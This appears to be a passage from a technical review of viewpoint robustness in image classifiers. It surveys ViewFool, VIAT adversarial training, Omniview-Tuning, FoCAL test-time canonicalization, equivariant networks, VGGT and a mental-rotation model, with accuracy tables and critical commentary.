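Even for rotation in the picture plane, the benefit of training depends on how the training examples are chosen. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, training on random rotations and shifts raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on rotated and shifted ImageNet pictures from 63.4% to 68.6%. Training on whichever of ten random versions the model handled worst raised it to 73.2%. Unlike the first method, this did not reduce accuracy on unchanged pictures, but it took about six times as long as standard training.

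Gains on small pictures don't reliably carry over to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, random rotations and shifts during training raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, but the same method added only 1.5 points on ImageNet. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) argues that robustness to rotations and shifts needn't reduce ordinary accuracy, but its comparison with specialised networks also uses CIFAR-10 and pictures of house numbers.

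### Searching for the hardest views

Showing a network the hidden sides of an object requires a 3D model or many photographs. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) starts with about 100 pictures of an object from different directions and fits a neural radiance field to them. A neural radiance field is a small network that stores the colour and density at each point in space, so a program can draw the object from positions that were not photographed.

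ViewFool then searches for views that a classifier gets wrong. It looks for a whole spread of views, described by a probability distribution $p$ over the camera's position and angle $v$:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p)$$

Here $R(v)$ is the picture from view $v$, $L$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$, and $H(p)$ is the entropy, which is larger when the views are more spread out. Without the entropy term, the search would settle on a range of views so narrow that someone with a real camera could easily miss it. Adding the term increased the standard deviation of the yaw angle from about 5 degrees to 22.

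The researchers tried training a classifier to be robust to unusual views, using 100 3D models. They limited the camera's range so that people could still recognise the objects, but they don't report testing whether people could.

| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally sampled | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| Random within the allowed range | 46.0% | 52.5% |
| Drawn from the distribution ViewFool found | 11.2% | 17.9% |

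The middle row is the better guide to everyday use. Random views lowered the networks' accuracy by 27 to 35 points, close to the average drop of 29.5 that Abbas and Deny found with a different set of objects. The last row shows how badly a network does on views chosen to make it fail.

The weak spots also appear with real objects. Dong and colleagues filmed eight objects from viewpoints close to those the search had found. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for each of seven objects, including a school bus that it called a "harmonica". It mislabelled none of the frames of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

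ImageNet-V is a test set of 10,000 of these renderings on a white background, with 100 for each 3D model. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Because the search targeted ResNet-50's failures, ImageNet-V, like ImageNet-A, can't show how common such failures are.

### Training on the hardest views

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, made a similar search part of training. Their method, VIAT, solves two nested problems:

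$$\min_{W} \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\big[L(f_W(R_i(v)), y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i) \Big)$$

The inner maximisation finds the views of each object $i$ on which the network's loss is highest. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights $W$ to reduce the loss on those views.

Suppose a network gives the label "kettle" a probability of 0.9 from the side, 0.6 from above and 0.1 from behind the handle. The losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30, so the inner step picks the view from behind the handle and the outer step trains on it. Once the probability for that view reaches 0.8, its loss is 0.22, and the inner step picks the view from above instead. If the views were chosen at random, two-thirds of the training would use the side and top views from the start.

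Repeating the full search after every change to the weights would take too long, so VIAT updates the hard views of only one object per class in each pass through the data. Half the time it also uses hard views from another object of the same class, because Ruan and colleagues noticed that different sofas, for instance, are hard to classify from similar views.

The experiment used 1,000 3D models, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Nine models per class were used for training and one for testing. Training mixed one rendering with every 32 ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures of the 100 classes and on hard views of the test objects.

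| Renderings added to training | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, hard views | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, hard views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Common views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Hard views (VIAT) | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

The gain generalized to new objects far better than in Alcorn and colleagues' retraining, which used only one 3D model per class. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

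The search accounts for only part of the improvement. Training on random views alone produced about half of ResNet-50's improvement and 70% of the transformer's. Even training on renderings of common views helped, by 10 points for ResNet-50 and 17 for the transformer, perhaps because the networks were adapting to rendered images.

The improvement shrinks on other test sets, especially on real photographs.

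| Test set | Standard ResNet-50 | Random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 28.2% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| ObjectNet | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| CO3D | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0% | 18.7% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 45.1% | 45.1% | 46.5% |

VIAT improved accuracy about as much on ImageNet-R, which doesn't test pose, as on ObjectNet, which does. The small gain on ObjectNet may therefore come from a general benefit of the training and have little to do with viewpoint. ObjectNet's photographs also contain clutter, small objects and unfamiliar designs, which training on renderings of isolated objects can't prepare a network for.

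The network trained with VIAT also learned little about the undersides of objects, because the pictures used to build each object's 3D representation were taken from the upper hemisphere.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) added a way to certify a classifier by calculating a radius of viewpoint change within which its accuracy is guaranteed. This guarantee is stronger evidence of robustness than a search that finds no mistakes, because a search can miss some.

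### Adapting vision-language models

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Omniview-Tuning* that training ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a GPU. For larger models such as CLIP, they therefore searched through images made in advance instead of searching with a renderer.

Researchers assembled 4.6 million rendered images and video frames of roughly 100,000 objects and had a vision-language model caption them. This model, too, misnamed objects seen from odd angles, such as calling a couch a bed. The researchers solved this by including the correct category in its prompt.

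For each object, the inner step finds the five views whose embeddings lie farthest from a weighted average of all its views. The outer step pulls those five embeddings towards the average, while also keeping the embeddings of pictures close to those of their captions. Pulling only these five is meant to preserve what the model has already learned. Training changes only about 7 million added weights in a model of 150 million.

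The table shows top-1 accuracy before and after this training for the smallest and largest of three OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP.

| Test set | Smallest, before | Smallest, after | Largest, before | Largest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.7% | 72.2% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 57.3% |
| MIRO, objects from many sides | 33.0% | 35.4% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
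| ImageNet | 66.5% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 65.0% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.6% | 45.8% | 63.2% | 61.9% |

Ruan and colleagues report larger average gains, of 9 to 10 points, on tests of viewpoint. Their averages include ImageNet-V+, a bigger successor to ImageNet-V, on which the models improved by 17 to 22 points. But the 1,000 objects in ImageNet-V+, from 100 classes, are apparently the same 3D models that VIAT used, and those were also in Omniview-Tuning's training data. Without ImageNet-V+, the average gain is 5 to 8 points. That is still a real improvement, and the models improved on OOD-CV, which uses photographs.

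The training also reduced accuracy on other pictures by more than the researchers' summary suggests. They report an average loss of 0.2 to 2.6 points on other kinds of unusual pictures, but that average includes a test on which the models improved. The smallest model lost about 11 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. The rise in ImageNet accuracy isn't evidence that the models kept their general knowledge, because the new training included ImageNet's training pictures. The largest model lost much less, so larger models may forget less.

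### Finding a better view at test time

A more recent method leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the picture. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) use TRELLIS, a generative model, to build a 3D object from a single picture. Their program, FoCAL, renders that object from directions 30 degrees apart and passes the most typical-looking view to the classifier. It measures how typical a view looks by combining two scores. One is higher when CLIP strongly matches the picture to some category, and the other is higher when the picture is easy for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to model.

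FoCAL raised accuracy on the worst views of rendered objects from 12% to 62%. On frames from CO3D's videos, accuracy rose by 27 or 44 points, depending on how the researchers chose the frames. These gains are hard to compare with those from training. The 44-point gain is for frames where the classifier had given the correct label a probability below 0.3, so it was already wrong about most of them, and almost any change would have raised its score. On frames the classifier already got right, FoCAL could introduce errors by generating a misleading object.

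TRELLIS has to predict the surfaces missing from the photograph. A photograph of the bottom of a kettle doesn't show whether the kettle has a spout, so the method works only if TRELLIS can predict from the base what the rest probably looks like. FoCAL is also slow, because it generates and scores every candidate view. For rotation in the picture plane, Singhal and colleagues could distinguish upright pictures from rotated ones 95% of the time with only two extra comparisons, so a system might be able to skip the full search for most pictures.

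No method can reliably recover an object from a view that hides its shape, such as a painting seen from the edge. A robot could instead move its camera, if it could detect when to do so. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a picture's embedding alone whether the view was unstable. The classifiers were right 82% to 97% of the time on rendered household objects and 72% to 77% on real videos, depending on the model that produced the embedding.

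### Networks with built-in symmetry

Designers can also build a rule about rotation into the network. A network $f$ is *invariant* to a rotation $T$ if rotating the input $x$ leaves the output the same, $f(Tx) = f(x)$. It is *equivariant* if rotating the input changes the output by a fixed operation $\varphi$, so that $f(Tx) = \varphi f(x)$.

Suppose a layer applies one filter in four orientations: up, right, down and left. A picture of an arrow pointing up gives the outputs $(9, 3, 0, 1)$. If the arrow turns clockwise to point right, the outputs become $(1, 9, 3, 0)$. Each number has moved one place along, so the layer is equivariant and $\varphi$ is "shift by one place". A later layer that keeps only the largest number outputs 9 both times, so its output is invariant. A network with only the upward filter would give 9 for the first picture and 1 for the second.

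This guarantee holds for every object, including ones the network has never seen, and doesn't require rotated images in training. But the designers have to specify the symmetry in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover rotation in depth, which brings new surfaces into view.

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, had a network learn the operation $\varphi$ from examples. An encoder turns each picture into 70 numbers, and $\varphi$ is a matrix that should change those numbers as a 36-degree rotation of the picture would. In training, the network sees two rotated copies of a digit, turned by $k_1$ and $k_2$ steps, and undoes both rotations:

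$$Z_1 = \varphi^{-k_1} f(x_1), \qquad Z_2 = \varphi^{-k_2} f(x_2)$$

Training pushes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ together and teaches the network to classify the digit from $Z_1$. At test time, the rotation is unknown, so the program tries every number of steps and keeps the one that brings the picture closest to stored examples of upright digits.

The training pictures were rotated by at most 72 degrees in either direction. Beyond that range, an ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the new network's stayed nearly constant at all angles. For example, the new network could handle a digit rotated by 144 degrees by undoing the same 36-degree step four times. Perin and Deny found that standard networks lack this kind of generalization.

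The scale of the test was tiny, though. Dinh and Deny used handwritten digits 28 pixels wide on a checkerboard background, turned or shifted only within the picture plane. They left out the digit 9 because an upside-down 6 looks like one. They say that nobody has yet made such methods work for out-of-distribution recognition on large, complex datasets, and they name several obstacles:

- No theory predicts how far beyond the training range the learned operation stays accurate.
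- It is unclear which layer of a deep network should contain it. One layer was enough for flat rotations, but rotation in depth may need many.
- It is also unclear what mathematical form the operation should take.

The method hasn't been run on ImageNet, so how much it would reduce ordinary accuracy there is unknown. Closed and folded objects would be even harder, because their changes of shape share no symmetry to learn.

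### Learning from many views of a scene

A network might also learn about three-dimensional shape without any built-in rule. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) studied VGGT, a transformer trained on sets of pictures taken from different places in the same scene. It learns to predict where each camera stood and how far away each point is. To do this well, it has to match points in one picture to the same points in another.

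The test is to pick the odd one out of three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object. VGGT was not trained on this task. The researchers gave it the pictures two at a time and compared its confidence in its depth estimates, which should be higher when both pictures show the same object. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first layers but was trained on separate pictures, scored 28.5.

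Trials that were hard for VGGT were also hard for people, who were right 92.5% of the time on the trials where its confidence was highest and 63.0% of the time where it was lowest.

Learning from many views is a plausible reason for VGGT's improvement over DINOv2, but the two models also differ in how they process pictures. VGGT processes two pictures together and can match them point by point, while DINOv2 summarises each picture separately and the researchers then compare the summaries. An object classifier gets only one picture, so it could use VGGT's point matching only if it also had stored pictures to compare with.

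### A model of mental rotation

*A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that can rotate an object internally. The network does a classic psychology task, which is to decide whether two figures, each made of ten cubes, are the same figure seen from different sides or mirror images.

The first part of the network converts each picture into a 3D grid of numbers that the program can rotate. The second part describes the figure as a series of steps from cube to cube, such as "up, up, left, back". The third part compares the two descriptions and outputs "same", "mirror image" or "rotate". The rotation can be a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn. After a rotation, the network describes the turned figure and makes another decision.

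On figures it had never seen, the model was right 96% of the time, compared with 91% for people. Pairs of ordinary ResNets or vision transformers were almost perfect on the figures they had trained on. On new figures they did no better than guessing, except when the rotation was in the picture plane. This fits the idea that standard networks learn the views of particular objects but not a general rule for rotation in depth.

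The model's success seems to depend more on a good 3D representation than on rotating the figures. Khazoum and colleagues also trained a version that compared the two descriptions directly, without rotation, and it scored 97%. When they removed the 3D grid instead, the network couldn't learn to describe the figures reliably. But every figure consisted of ten cubes, stood upright and turned only about its vertical axis, so the task was much easier than building a 3D representation of any household object from one photograph.

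Nobody seems to have shown that either VGGT or the mental-rotation model improves object naming. Both only determine whether two pictures show the same shape, which a network can do without identifying the shape as a kettle. As a first test of VGGT, researchers could train a single layer to name objects from its internal outputs, do the same for DINOv2, and compare the two on upright and tipped-over objects. This would take little compute. It is also unclear whether mental rotation suits object naming, because psychologists still debate whether people use it to recognise everyday objects at all.
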